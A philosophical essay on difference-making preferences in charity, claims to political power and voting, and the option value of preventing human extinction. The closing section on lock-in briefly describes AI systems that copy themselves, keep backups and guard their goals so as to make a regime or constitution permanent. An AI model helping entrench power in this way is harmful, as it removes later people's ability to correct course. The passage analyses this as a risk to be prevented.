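Measuring a person's difference this way requires a view about what counts as doing nothing. Suppose a man gives £50 a month by standing order. The difference he makes this month is zero if doing nothing means letting the payments continue, but £50 if it means not giving. Greaves and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that we can settle such questions. One could instead compare each pair of options directly, but they say this would give a risk-averse person circular preferences.

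### The severe landslide

Jon hears that a landslide has trapped people in a neighbouring town, and he can help with little sacrifice. If the landslide is severe, his help will save 6 people and 14 will still die. If it is mild, his help will save 2 people and 1 will still die. He should obviously help in either case. But if he always prefers a world in which he makes a bigger difference, he will hope that the landslide is severe, even though 13 more people would die.

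Greaves and colleagues compare this with Jon's attitude to his own health. Suppose a severe illness would take 20 years off his life and therapy could restore 6 of them, while a mild illness would take 3 years and therapy could restore 2. It would be crazy for him to hope for the severe illness so that he could save more years, and Greaves and colleagues see no reason to judge the landslide differently.

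Jon's preference can't lead him to do anything harmful, though. If he could make the landslide less severe, the lives saved would count toward the difference he made, so he would want to do it. He could also restrict his preference to choosing between actions in a given situation, and not use it to rank situations. Greaves and colleagues therefore don't treat this case as decisive.

The economist Brian Duncan had already described people like Jon in *A theory of impact philanthropy* (2004), which models a donor who wants to make a difference personally, rather than one who cares only about good outcomes or one who enjoys giving. He observes that such a donor "cannot enjoy saving children if the children save themselves". Suppose the first £1,000 given to a clinic treats its ten sickest patients, and the next £1,000 treats ten who would probably have recovered anyway. A donor who cares about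 the patients is pleased to learn that someone else has already given the first £1,000, but an impact philanthropist is disappointed because her own gift would now do less.

This motive can reduce the total that people give. It can also set donors against charities because, as Duncan argues, impact philanthropists prefer to target their gifts. They also have a reason to regret gifts that increase the recipients' power. If a village learns to maintain its own well, it no longer needs the donor who used to pay for repairs.

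It isn't clear how many donors would be sorry to receive help, and the findings of two studies on why people give don't settle it. If a sponsor matches a donor's £100, the charity gets £200 and she is £100 poorer. Giving £200 and getting half of it back in tax has the same result, so if she cared only about what she and the charity ended up with, she should respond to both offers in the same way. In *Impure Impact Giving*, Hungerman and Ottoni-Wilhelm (2018) estimated how people responded to matches and tax rebates outside the laboratory, with large sums at stake. The results contradicted existing models of giving but fitted their new theory, which allows for the "warm glow" people get from giving. However, Ottoni-Wilhelm, Vesterlund and Xie measured how much people reduced their own gifts when others gave more, and found that warm glow was weak and that concern for the outcome largely explained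 why people gave.

### Swap and sweeten

Difference-making preferences are more troubling when people don't know what their actions will achieve. Mustafa has $1,000 to give away. One charity distributes bednets against malaria and another treats children for worms. He thinks that the bednets do slightly more good on average, but that each charity has a 50 per cent chance of doing no good in the long run. If he splits the money, the chance that he does no good may fall to 25 per cent.

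Greaves and colleagues say that people who prefer to split their donations often justify it by risk aversion, which means preferring a certain amount of something to a gamble with the same average. But $1,000 hardly affects the risk in how good the world is overall, so this justification makes sense only if Mustafa is averse to risk in the difference *he* makes. The same attitude could explain why people fund health programmes rather than take a tiny chance of preventing human extinction.

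Greaves and colleagues use a case they call "Swap and sweeten" to argue that this kind of risk aversion conflicts with benevolence. A fair coin will determine how good the world is, and an agent can do nothing or choose A, B or C. The number x can be any amount above zero.

| Option | World if heads | World if tails | Agent's difference if heads | Agent's difference if tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
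| Do nothing | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 20 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 10 | 20 + x | 0 | 20 + x |
| C | 10 | 20 | 0 | 20 |

A and C are equally good for the world, because each gives an even chance of 10 or 20, and it doesn't matter which side of the coin goes with which result. B is the same as C if the coin lands heads and better if it lands tails. So B is better than C, and therefore better than A.

Economists say that B *stochastically dominates* A, meaning that B gives at least as high a chance as A of reaching any given level of goodness, and a higher chance of reaching some level. Here, both are certain to reach 10 and have a 50 per cent chance of reaching 20, but only B has any chance of exceeding 20. A still gives the better world if the coin lands heads. But someone who cares only about how good the world is, and doesn't know how the coin will land, has no reason to choose A.

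An agent averse to risk in her own impact looks at the last two columns instead. With A she is certain to make a difference of 10, while with B she might make none. If x were zero, both options would make the same difference on average, so she would prefer A because it is certain. She will still prefer A when x is slightly above zero, unless a tiny change in x can reverse her preference.

We can work out how much she would sacrifice if her utility were the square root of the difference she made. She then prefers A as long as

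√10 > ½ × √(20 + x),

which means that x is less than 20. A footnote in the 2022 working paper gives the limit as 2.5, but the figures in its table give 20. If x is 19, B improves the world by 19.5 on average and A by only 10, yet she still chooses A.

From the point of view of benevolence, she is mistaken to treat B as a failure when the coin lands heads, because the world is already at 10 without her help. *Decision Making Under Multidimensional Risk* (2026) proves more generally that, except in trivial cases, people who evaluate some sources of income separately from the rest will sometimes choose a dominated option. An agent averse to risk in her own impact similarly separates the good she does from all the other good in the world.

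One could object that the case is unusual because the coin determines both how well the world is doing and how much good B does. Real charities are rarely like that. Suppose a safe gift would certainly save two lives and a risky one would have an even chance of saving five or none. If we knew exactly how good the rest of the world would be, the risky gift wouldn't dominate the safe one, because the safe gift would have a better chance of making the world at least two lives better.

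But nobody knows how good the rest of the world will be. Tarsney (2018), in *Exceeding Expectations*, shows that with enough uncertainty about this, and under certain conditions, an option with a higher expected value often does stochastically dominate a safer one. Take any level of goodness, and suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that the rest of the world will fall short of it by up to one life, a 1 per cent chance that it will fall short by one to two lives, and so on. The safe gift makes up a shortfall of up to two lives, so it raises the chance of reaching that level by 2 percentage points. The risky gift has a 50 per cent chance of making up a shortfall of up to five, so it raises the chance by 2.5 points. If something similar holds at every level, the risky gift dominates. So the conflict with benevolence may also arise in ordinary giving.

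*Better difference-making views* suggests avoiding the problem by sorting each option's possible outcomes from worst to best before comparing them. In "Swap and sweeten", doing nothing gives 0 and 10, A gives 10 and 20, and B gives 10 and 20 + x. Compared in that order, A makes a difference of 10 and 10, and B makes a difference of 10 and 10 + x, so even a cautious agent prefers B. But these are not the differences she would actually make, since B changes nothing if the coin lands heads. Someone who wants to have made a real difference may not find this version appealing.

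### When everyone plays safe

Rio and Renzo each choose between two ways of saving lives. Safe saves two lives for certain but also causes a small harm, equal to losing x lives. Risky saves either four lives or none, with equal chances, and if both men choose it, exactly one of them will succeed. The total effect, in lives, depends on both choices:

| | Rio chooses Safe | Rio chooses Risky |
|---|---|---|
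| **Renzo chooses Safe** | 4 − 2x | 2 − x or 6 − x |
| **Renzo chooses Risky** | 2 − x or 6 − x | 4 |

Suppose x is 0.5 and both men have the square-root attitude to their own impact. Safe is worth √1.5, or about 1.22, to each, and Risky is worth ½ × √4 = 1, so both choose Safe and the total is 3. If both had chosen Risky, the total would certainly have been 4. If they had instead had the square-root attitude to the *total*, each would have chosen Risky whatever he expected the other to do.

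In a prisoner's dilemma, both players get a result they like less than one they could have reached together. Rio and Renzo aren't in that position, because if both had chosen Risky, whichever of them failed to save anyone would have preferred the result of playing safe. They satisfy their preferences and still leave the world worse than it could have been.

Benevolent people can also get bad results together. Two friends who want to meet for lunch may go to different restaurants because each guesses wrong about where the other will be. Greaves and colleagues blame the friends' beliefs, not their benevolence. They therefore define a stricter kind of failure, *strong collective defeat*, in which everyone agrees on the probabilities of events outside their control. A combination of choices is stable if nobody would want to change their own choice while the others kept theirs. Strong collective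 defeat occurs when, for every stable combination, some other available combination could turn out better and could not turn out worse.

This can't happen to people who all maximise the same expected value. For them, the combination with the highest expected value is always stable, because nobody could improve on it alone. No other combination could be better in some cases and worse in none.

But it can happen to benevolent people who have different attitudes to risk in the total number of lives saved. Suppose Hong dislikes such risk and Liu doesn't mind it. In one example, Hong can reduce the spread of outcomes by choosing option B, whatever Liu does, though slightly fewer lives are saved. Liu can raise the average number saved by choosing B, whatever Hong does. So both choose B, even though slightly more lives would have been saved, however things turned out, if both had chosen A. Greaves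 and colleagues say that benevolence may require one particular attitude to risk, or that we could exclude such cases from the definition because Hong and Liu have failed to coordinate, whereas Rio and Renzo fail despite having identical attitudes.

Rio and Renzo could avoid the problem by caring about the risk in what they achieve *together*. But stopping at two people seems arbitrary, and if they included everyone, they would be close to caring about the world as a whole.

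The same thing can happen when people dislike unknown probabilities. One urn contains 50 red and 50 black balls, and another contains 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Bussaba and Rochana each choose an urn to bet on, and one ball is drawn from each urn. Bussaba wins if the ball from her urn is black, and Rochana wins if the ball from hers is red. A win saves 10 lives with the known urn and slightly more with the unknown one. If each woman wants to know her own chances, both will choose the known urn, so exactly one of them will win and save 10 lives. If both had chosen the unknown urn, exactly one would still have won, and she would have saved more.

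In another example, Catalina can befriend either or both of two parties before an election, and nobody can say how likely each is to win. Afterwards, she can improve the country in proportion to how close she is to the winner. If she dislikes uncertainty about her own contribution, she will befriend both parties, so that her influence is the same whoever wins. If she instead dislikes uncertainty about how well the country will do, she has a reason to befriend only the party she expects to govern worse, because her help would narrow the gap between the two outcomes.

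### Making the most difference on average

None of this counts against someone who simply maximises the expected difference she makes. For any option,

expected difference = expected goodness if she takes it − expected goodness if she does nothing.

The amount subtracted is the same for every option, so the option with the highest expected difference also has the highest expected goodness. In "Swap and sweeten", doing nothing has an expected goodness of 5. A raises this to 15 and B raises it to 15 + x/2, so she chooses B. She could still hope, like Jon, to face a worse disaster, but she would make the same choices as a benevolent person who maximised expected goodness.

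The version published in *Philosophical Studies* (Greaves et al. 2024) therefore concludes only that people who aim at benevolence must take care when they think in terms of making a difference. It doesn't follow that every difference-making preference is wrong, because morality may include more than benevolence. Greaves and colleagues still think Jacinta's choice is wrong, since benevolence should be the main concern when a child is drowning.

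### A meaningful life

Many people still feel drawn to difference-making preferences after understanding these cases. Greaves and colleagues suggest that such people may want their own lives to be more meaningful. If Jacinta rescues the child, she has done something significant with her day. If Mustafa's money achieves nothing, he may feel he gave it up for nothing, however well the rest of the world is doing. This would explain why people care about risk in their own impact, because a life doesn't become more meaningful through good that would have happened anyway.

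Greaves and colleagues accept that this makes the preferences understandable, but doubt that it justifies them. Many donors hope to find meaning *through* benevolence. Once these donors see that a preference works against benevolence, they can't coherently think that acting on it makes their lives more meaningful in that way. Greaves and colleagues think being truly benevolent is more meaningful than settling for a "semi-egoistic halfway house".

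This reply is good against someone who wants above all to be benevolent, but weaker against someone who openly wants something else too. An architect may want to design her town's hospital herself, even though a colleague would design one just as good. She might want the achievement, in Hurka's sense, or want to be important, which on Kahane's account means making a large difference to what has value. She needn't claim this is benevolence, and nobody is worse off if she gets the job. But if her colleague's hospital would save more patients, her wish for a meaningful life seems a poor reason to design the hospital herself.

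The English philosopher Bernard Williams offered another reason to care about one's own actions. In his 1973 example, Jim arrives in a South American town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives. Their captain offers to free nineteen if Jim will shoot the other one. Williams thought Jim probably should accept, but he objected to theories that make the answer obvious. He argued that each of us is specially responsible for what we do ourselves, and that a theory undermines people's integrity if it requires them to set aside their deepest commitments whenever doing so would increase the total good.

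Greaves and colleagues allow that a person's direct causal role can matter morally in this way. But they point out that Jim's reluctance to shoot isn't presented as benevolence, whereas people who want to make a difference often believe they are being benevolent. Jim also wants to avoid being the cause of a death, which is different from wanting to be the cause of a rescue. Integrity may give a doctor a reason to stay with patients she has cared for all her life when she could do slightly more good elsewhere. It gives her much less reason to displace a better doctor, since she is committed to her patients' health.

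If power is good in itself, benevolent people have to count it among the goods they promote. That might give them some reason to prefer a rescue by a person to one by an automatic lifebuoy, if the child would be equally safe. But it gives Jacinta no benevolent reason to jump in first, because Abdullah would gain as much from being the rescuer as she would. She could justify wanting the power for herself only by appealing to the special concern that people may have for their own lives, and that concern is a weak reason to lower a child's chance of survival. It also gives Jon no good reason to hope for the severe landslide, because although he would have the power to save four more people, the thirteen others who died would lose all their power.

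## Are people owed political power even when it improves no outcome?

Jacinta had no good claim to be the one who saved the child. But many people think every adult has a claim to a vote, usually regardless of how wisely they would use it. A vote is a small share of power over others, because it helps determine which laws everybody must obey. If people have a claim to that share even where it improves nothing, at least one kind of power matters for more than its results.

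Voting often improves outcomes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Democracy*, African Americans secured many more benefits from the state after they regained the vote in 1965, and Amartya Sen found no case of a substantial famine in an independent democracy with a fairly free press. Bagg argues that competitive elections and universal suffrage make it harder for an elite to capture the state. The dispute is whether people would still have a claim to vote if they could get all these benefits without voting.

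### Five people on a rope

Richard Arneson (2004), in *Democracy is not intrinsically just*, thinks people are not owed political power when it improves no outcome. He borrows the principle that "things belong to people who are good for them" from a character in a play by Bertolt Brecht. Arneson supports democracy, but he thinks a person has a right to political power only so far as her having it leads to the best results overall. He thinks it is as wrong to say that everyone is born with a right to an equal say as it is to give nobles power because of their birth.

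The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes this argument to him:

- Political power involves some people exercising power over others.
- Only the protection of a person's interests or rights can justify exercising power over her.
- So only the quality of the resulting decisions can justify a distribution of political power.

Arneson (2019) supports the conclusion with an example in *Reconsidering Nondemocratic Political Regimes*. Five strangers are in danger high on a mountain and must climb down on one rope. Three are experienced mountaineers and two have never climbed. The novices want an equal say in choosing the route, since the choice affects all five equally. The mountaineers refuse and, being stronger, get their way. Arneson sides with the mountaineers because he thinks nobody has a right to take part in a decision if their participation would make the decision worse and seriously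 harm others. He would say the same if the worst danger were broken bones or a night in the cold, or if the descent took the rest of their lives.

He doesn't conclude that experts have a right to rule. They might make better laws and still do less good than a democracy, for example if having a vote makes people more public-spirited. He also thinks we have no idea how to design a neutral test for knowledge of what justice requires.

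The mountain example shows at most that bad results can outweigh a claim to a say. To test whether the novices have such a claim at all, we can suppose that their votes would do no harm. If the three mountaineers always agree, they will win every vote by at least three to two, so the novices can never change the route. On Arneson's view, refusing the novices a vote would still not wrong them, as long as it had no other bad effects. Anyone who disagrees has to say what the novices are missing, which can hardly be control over the route, since a vote would not give them any.

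### A say that everyone can see

Thomas Christiano, in *The Constitution of Equality*, would say that they are missing public recognition as equals. He thinks laws must treat people as equals in ways that those people can see. His argument runs roughly as follows:

- Everyone's interests matter equally.
- People are biased and often mistaken about their own interests and other people's.
- Everyone has a fundamental interest in being able to see that others are treating her as an equal.
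- When people disagree about how to shape the society they share, only an equal say for each of them meets all these demands.

Suppose a council secretly gives everyone's interests equal weight and then builds a road through a fishing village. The villagers can't tell whether the council considered them fairly or forgot about them. If they had the same vote as everyone else, they could at least see that nobody's judgement counted for more than theirs. An equal say realises public equality, and Christiano writes in *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality* that democracy has intrinsic value in this sense.

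This weakens Arneson's argument, because an equal say now protects an interest of the people subject to power, as his second premise requires. It does this without having to cause anything further, since having an equal say is part of being publicly treated as an equal. Arneson could add equal treatment to the results he counts, but he would then have to allow a government to trade it for other benefits.

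Equal votes may be little comfort to people who always lose. If 60 per cent of a town always votes one way and 40 per cent the other, the smaller group will never win. Christiano holds that public equality also forbids majorities from abolishing other people's votes or basic liberties. This protects the minority from the worst treatment but doesn't help it win any votes.

In *Rule Over None II*, Kolodny (2014) defends democracy on grounds of social equality, not because it gives people what they want, makes them self-governing or offers them valuable civic activity. Kolodny (2023) extends the idea to paternalism and corruption, arguing that people have a claim to stand neither above nor below anyone else. Political decisions matter especially because the state uses force, and whoever controls force can usually determine who gets other kinds of power.

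Representative government is a problem for this view because officials have much more power over policy than the people who elect them. Kolodny's position, as Arneson explains it, is that unavoidable inequalities are less objectionable the more their terms are set by decisions over which everyone has equal influence. Arneson replies with the example of Northern Ireland in the mid-twentieth century, where a stable Protestant majority could have used free elections to pass laws that subordinated Catholics, creating a rigid hierarchy in which everyone had a vote. *Democracy and Social Equality* argues, conversely, that inequalities of political power don't in themselves make people socially unequal, although they may lead to social inequality.

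Arneson points out that Kolodny's view requires equal influence only if somebody has some influence. Suppose one town votes on its laws, another uses a tamper-proof machine to draw them by lot from a list of reasonable proposals, and the laws turn out equally good. Although nobody in the second town has any power over its laws, nobody stands above anyone else, so the residents have no complaint under Kolodny's principle. Viehoff, in *Democratic Equality and Political Authority*, also counts coin flips and lots among the ways to uphold political equality.

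Someone can have a claim to as much political power as others have even if power isn't good in itself. Similarly, if a club gave a worthless badge to every member except one, the excluded member could reasonably object, even if the only thing of value she lacked was equal treatment.

### One vote in a million

We can work out how much power a single voter has. Suppose a million other people vote in a contest between two candidates, and each is equally likely to choose either, independently of the rest. One more vote decides the result only if the others split exactly in half. The chance of this is about

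√(2 / (π × 1,000,000)) ≈ 0.0008,

or 1 in 1,250. It falls steeply if the race leans even slightly:

| Chance that each other voter chooses the favourite | Chance that one more vote decides |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 1,250 |
| 50.1% | 1 in 9,300 |
| 50.2% | 1 in 3.7 million |
| 51% | 1 in 10⁹⁰ |

In practice nobody knows exactly how far a race leans. If every figure from 45 to 55 per cent is equally likely, the chance is about 1 in 100,000.

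Even a small chance of deciding an election can be worth having if the stakes are large. If the better candidate would make a million people £100 better off each, a 1 in 100,000 chance of deciding the election is worth £1,000 to them in total. A benevolent person therefore has a reason to vote. But if officials strike a woman's name off the register, her complaint seems just as strong when her candidate is certain to win, or when she would have voted for the worse one. The chance of improving the outcome doesn't explain why she has a complaint in those cases.

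Someone might answer that a lopsided race doesn't reduce her power, just as the member of Barry's committee has one vote in five however her colleagues vote. If we measure this lasting power by giving equal weight to every way the others could vote, it is 1 in 1,250 whatever they actually think.

However, people's complaints don't correspond to the size of this capacity either. If the number of other voters grew from one million to four million, her chance of being decisive would fall to about 1 in 2,500. If instead half of the original million received a second vote, it would fall only to about 1 in 2,000. She would lose more power in the first case, but she could complain that the law treated her as less than an equal only in the second. She seems to have a claim to equal standing rather than to a particular amount of power.

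Her power may still have had value, because a person can lose something good without anyone wronging her, as when a neighbour's trees grow and block her view. The value might also belong to the voters as a group, since together they completely determine the result, even though each of them almost never does. In *Equality, Democracy, and Constitution*, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin compares democracy to an orchestra, which can play a symphony that no musician could play alone. On this view, the town that votes may have something that the town with the machine lacks, though it is harder to see how the people who lose every vote share in it.

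### Impact and influence

Dworkin's distinction between impact and influence explains why people with equal votes may still have very unequal power. A person's impact is the difference she can make on her own by voting. Her influence also includes the difference she can make by leading others to vote as she does. A newspaper owner and one of her readers have the same impact. But if the owner could bring out 1,000 extra voters for her candidate in an evenly balanced contest among a million others, she would turn defeat into victory about a third of the time.

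Equal impact is too weak to explain why democracies need free speech, because a censored citizen still has one vote. Citizens and officials also cannot have equal impact, since even a junior member of Congress has far more impact on national policy than a voter. Equality among ordinary citizens alone would not be enough, because they are also equal under a dictatorship, where none of them has any power.

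Dworkin also rejects equal influence as a goal. He thinks we can object to a Rockefeller's political influence because it is unjust for anyone to be so rich. To test whether unequal influence is bad in itself, he imagines a society that has dealt with unjust wealth and discrimination. He sees no defect in some people there still having more influence because they have studied harder or because others admire how they have lived.

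He also thinks that pursuing equal influence would spoil politics, because citizens should care about whether decisions are right. If they worried about having too much or too little influence, they would be treating power as a resource to divide up, and campaigning would become "a pointless minuet of deference". This seems overstated. A barrister can believe completely in her client's innocence and still accept a time limit on her speech, and a campaigner can accept a spending limit without holding back her best arguments.

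His first argument is stronger. Estlund, in *Political Quality*, adds that no democratic theorist he knows of regrets the extra influence people gain by offering good reasons. If equal respect allows that influence, it can't require equal influence in general. Li (2022) criticises Dworkin's arguments and argues that Estlund's fail. But someone who accepts unequal influence can still insist on equal votes. A persuasive neighbour has to convince people, who can still disagree, whereas a second vote counts whether or not anyone agrees.

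### When one person's gain is another's loss

Estlund also considers the argument that influence should be equal because it is a competitive good. Paying some people more may make everyone richer if they produce more as a result, but giving some people more influence leaves the rest with less. He replies that unequal influence could still be better for everyone if it comes with wider discussion, which tends to produce better decisions. Suppose a town lifts a ban on paid leaflets. Richer residents gain influence, but everyone hears more arguments and the town chooses a better hospital. The poorer residents are better off if power is only a means, but if it is also good in itself, they have lost something that the better hospital must make up for.

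Whether power's intrinsic value favours equality depends on how that value grows as a person gets more power. Suppose 100 people face 100 equally important decisions about their common life. Either each person makes one decision, or one person makes them all.

| How value grows with the number of decisions | Total if each makes one | Total if one person makes all |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion | 100 | 100 |
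| As the square root | 100 | 10 |
| As the square | 100 | 10,000 |

So the claim that power over others is good in itself does not by itself support either equal or concentrated power. If, as Hurka suggests, each extension of a person's reach adds less value than the last, that would favour spreading power out. Defending concentration would require a reason to think that each further decision is worth more to a person who already makes many.

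Voting seems to give a better argument for equality only if we count close results many times. If 1,000,001 people each have a 1 in 1,250 chance of deciding an election, their chances add up to about 800, compared with 1 for a dictator, who is certain to decide. When a candidate wins by a single vote, this total counts the result 500,001 times, once for each supporter who could have changed it. If we instead divide the credit for each result among everyone who voted for the winner, the total is 1 under either system.

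None of these sums includes the loss to the people under someone's power. If a landlord's power to evict is as bad for the tenant as it is good for the landlord, the two cancel out.

Defenders of power's intrinsic value can reply that power may be good in itself even if some people can have more of it only when others have less. Winning a chess tournament is an achievement even though everyone else has to lose. But we can't work out who should win from the value of winning. Defenders would likewise need a separate principle of fairness to settle who gets power, and that principle could require equal votes even where giving all the power to a dictator would create more total value.

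They could also hold that only the power to bring things about and to run one's own life is good in itself, not power over others. Then they wouldn't have to count a tyrant's power over his subjects as good, and one person's gain would less often be another's loss. But this view gives little support to a claim to vote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Carol Gould's argument that people need an equal say in collective decisions to control their own lives, because those decisions shape the conditions they live in. However, anyone who is outvoted lives under conditions that other people chose, and even a voter on the winning side would nearly always have lived under the same laws if she had stayed at home.

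## Is keeping humanity's options open a reason to protect its future?

People who will live a century from now have no vote today, although some of today's decisions will bind them. Human extinction would go further and leave nobody with any power at all. One argument for preventing it treats humanity's survival as Arrow and Fisher treated a wilderness, as something to keep while we find out what it is worth:

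- We don't know whether the future will be good or bad, or exactly what would make it good.
- Extinction is permanent, but if humanity survives, later people can still choose to end it.
- Later people will know more than we do.
- So we should protect humanity's survival for now, whatever we think of its prospects.

Bostrom wrote in 2013 that if we are profoundly uncertain about our ultimate aims, there is great option value in preserving our ability to recognise value and steer the future towards it. MacAskill wrote in 2014 that if humanity continues to exist, it can always let itself die out later or, more realistically, become much smaller. Both passages appear in Rozendal's *Extinction risk reduction has little option value*, a section of the master's thesis *Uncertainty about the expected moral value of the long-term future* (2019). Toby Ord also argues for protecting the long-term future,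 but according to 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on why the long-term future of humanity matters*, he thinks several moral outlooks support this, of which keeping options open is only one, so he could still make his case without it.

The argument from option value matters most for people who doubt that the future will be good, since optimists already have a reason to want humanity to survive. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, describes survival as a gamble that could go well or very badly. Ord writes about what humanity could achieve ("potential, not prophecy"), and Mogensen points out that a pessimist might agree that humanity has this potential but predict that it won't fulfil it. If the argument works, even this pessimist should want humanity to continue for now.

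Extinction is a little less final than the argument assumes. Rozendal notes that Earth may remain habitable for a few hundred million to a billion years, so another civilisation could arise. But nobody could choose to bring humanity back after learning that its future would have been good.

### Who would stop a bad future?

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a good future is worth 100 and has a probability of 0.4, a bad one is worth −100 and has a probability of 0.6, and extinction now is worth 0. If nobody ever stops a bad future, survival is worth

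0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 100 = −20.

If later people stop a share *s* of the bad futures, early enough that these are worth 0 instead of −100, survival is worth

40 − 60 × (1 − s),

which is positive only if *s* is more than 1/3. So the argument persuades this pessimist only if later people would stop more than one bad future in three.

The forum post *The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed* argues that people in the worst futures are very unlikely to choose extinction. They would have to reflect carefully, care about everyone affected and coordinate with one another, and a world full of such people is unlikely to have become so terrible. Rozendal distinguishes between later people being able to change course and being willing to. Survival includes a real option to stop only if both are true, but people who are that wise, powerful and well coordinated would probably have a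 good future anyway.

The objection is older than either text. Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018), in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, expected most future harm to come from indifferent or malicious agents, who would make worse decisions than we would. They still favoured reducing extinction risk, but on other grounds.

The threshold of one in three is also too low if people stop only the milder bad futures. Suppose half of the bad futures are mild, at −20, and half are terrible, at −180, so that the average is still −100. In the mild ones, decent people are in charge and always stop. In the terrible ones, nobody does. Later people then stop half of all bad futures, but survival is still worth less than nothing:

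0.4 × 100 − 0.3 × 180 = −14.

The power to stop can also do harm. Rozendal mentions that a small group might end humanity when its future looked overwhelmingly positive. The table shows how much depends on which futures people stop:

| What later people stop | Value of survival |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −20 |
| One bad future in three | 0 |
| Half of the bad futures, chosen at random | +10 |
| Half of the bad futures at random, and a quarter of the good ones | 0 |
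| Only the milder half of the bad futures | −14 |

The option is also easy to count twice. The probability of 0.6 could be the chance that the future *starts* to go badly, or the chance that it turns out badly after everyone has acted. The second already accounts for the possibility that later people will stop or reform a bad future, so the value of −20 for survival does too. Pessimists about the future usually seem to mean the second. If so, the argument gives them no additional reason to protect humanity, though it may give them reason to check whether they underestimated people's ability to change course.

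### How much of the argument is left?

Lukas Gloor, quoted in *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed*, makes the same objection but thinks some option value remains, because even careful and compassionate people might have some harm left to prevent and might discover considerations that change how we should think about it. He concludes that option value adds "quite a bit" to the importance of preventing extinction, but not an overwhelming amount.

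His concession is strongest when we are unsure what is valuable, rather than how events will turn out. Suppose decent people are certain to be in charge, but we don't know whether most people's happiness can make up for the severe suffering of a few. If it can, humanity's future is worth 100, and if it can't, −140. If both are equally likely, the expected value of survival is −20. If those in charge could find the answer and would act on it, the expected value would be 50. The objection about terrible worlds doesn't apply here, because people can be wise and kind without yet knowing the answer to a hard ethical question.

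One commenter on the post doubts that even reflective people would choose well. They might endorse harsh retribution, punish outsiders severely, or accept an enormous risk of suffering for enormous benefits. The commenter thinks the argument works best for a person keeping her *own* options open, and that humanity as a whole is a very different agent. Nobody else would be reassured if machines that wanted to fill the universe with paperclips first paused to reflect on whether the paperclips should be green or blue.

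The valley case does differ in this way. The council that waited was roughly the same one that would later decide, and it would judge the result by the same standard. Someone who leaves humanity's future to strangers has to trust their values as well as their knowledge.

Another commenter complains that the title makes the objection sound too general, since the objection counts only against using option value to argue for preventing extinction. The post's conclusion is also moderate. It says that some resources should go towards making the future better if humanity survives, and doesn't recommend making extinction more likely.

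### Ten thousand years of philosophy

The long reflection is one proposal for making later people better judges. MacAskill described it in an interview, Wiblin and Harris (2018), *Will MacAskill fears our descendants will probably see us as moral monsters*. Humanity would first reduce the risk of extinction almost to zero. It would then put off settling the stars, or building civilisation in any particular way, while perhaps 10 billion people spent 10,000 years working out what is valuable. People with very different values could all support this, because each could hope that the others would come to share their view.

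MacAskill argues that 10,000 years is a very short time for a species that may last billions of years. If humanity lasts one billion years, the pause would be like about seven hours of an 80-year life. Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, quotes suggested lengths from Ord's "centuries (or more)" to a million years, and calls the idea spectacularly bad.

*What is existential security* reports that Ord proposes a three-part strategy in *The Precipice* (2020). Humanity first reaches existential security, a state in which the risk of an existential catastrophe is low and stays low. It then undertakes the long reflection, and only afterwards sets out to achieve its potential. An existential catastrophe is either extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of what humanity could have become.

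The order matters because even small risks build up. If the risk of catastrophe were 1 in 10,000 each year, humanity would have only a 37 per cent chance of completing a 10,000-year reflection, compared with 99 per cent if the yearly risk were 1 in a million.

But getting the risk that low may require people to settle some of the most important questions before the reflection begins. *Long reflection*, a reference article, describes the objection that humanity could hardly eliminate these risks without large, irreversible steps in global governance, space settlement and the enhancement of people's minds.

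*The long reflection as the great stagnation* raises a different worry, that a pause might make people worse at thinking. Commerce and engineering reward those who understand how the world works. If a long reflection restricted growth, people could gain mainly at one another's expense, and they would have more reason to use moral arguments as propaganda. MacAskill suggests that migration could be a check, since people tend to move to societies where life is better. But a society that relied on immigrants instead of raising children might look slightly more attractive than the society that raised those immigrants, even though it couldn't exist without that society. The article recommends reflecting while growth and settlement continue.

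That would avoid stagnation but give up much of what the pause was for. Anthony DiGiovanni, also quoted in the post on option value, warns that once civilisations are separated by astronomical distances, they may be much less able to coordinate on any moral aim. They might then learn things too late to act on them together.

### When later people cannot change things

Humanity could survive and still lose its options through lock-in, which occurs when a civilisation enters a state it is extremely unlikely ever to leave, for example because certain values or institutions have become permanent. Lock-in can occur on a small scale when a founder gives a charity a very specific mission, which can become increasingly absurd as circumstances change. MacAskill calls this the "dead hand problem" in Conversations with Tyler's *William MacAskill on Effective Altruism, Moral Progress, and Cultural Innovation*.

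*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), published by the research organisation Forethought, argues that lock-in on a much larger scale is at least as likely this century as extinction. One route is artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities). Rulers die and their successors change their minds, but an AI system that enforced a constitution could copy itself exactly, store backups in many places and compare itself with the original to check that its goals hadn't changed. A dictator who could hold power for only ten years might use that time to secure another twenty, and then acquire AI that made the regime permanent.

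The other route is the division of space. Star systems may be much easier to defend than to attack, because they are so far apart. If so, the groups that first acquired them could keep them indefinitely, along with the values they held at the time.

Such a division would make the future's value a matter of degree. Suppose one group would use its resources well and the rest would achieve nothing of value. If the good group gets 30 per cent of the resources, the future is worth 30 on a scale where the best possible future is worth 100. With a 1 per cent risk of extinction beforehand, its expected value is 29.7. Eliminating that risk would add 0.3, but raising the good group's share from 30 to 31 per cent would add 0.99. On these figures, a small shift of power to the good group matters more than eliminating the risk.

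Preventing extinction and preventing lock-in can also conflict. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a case in which terrorists will soon be able to kill everyone with biological weapons. A strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction this century from 1 per cent to zero, but it would be more authoritarian and less diverse, making civilisation permanently 5 per cent less valuable. If a future without this government is worth 100, refusing it has an expected value of 99 and accepting it has an expected value of 95, so refusing is better even though it leaves humanity less likely to survive. Accepting would be better only if the risk it removed were above 5 per cent.

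The same article proposes delaying lock-in or improving it. Governments could temporarily ban anyone from claiming resources in space, or make major treaties expire unless later governments renew them. They could also prevent any single country or company from dominating the institutions that govern advanced AI.

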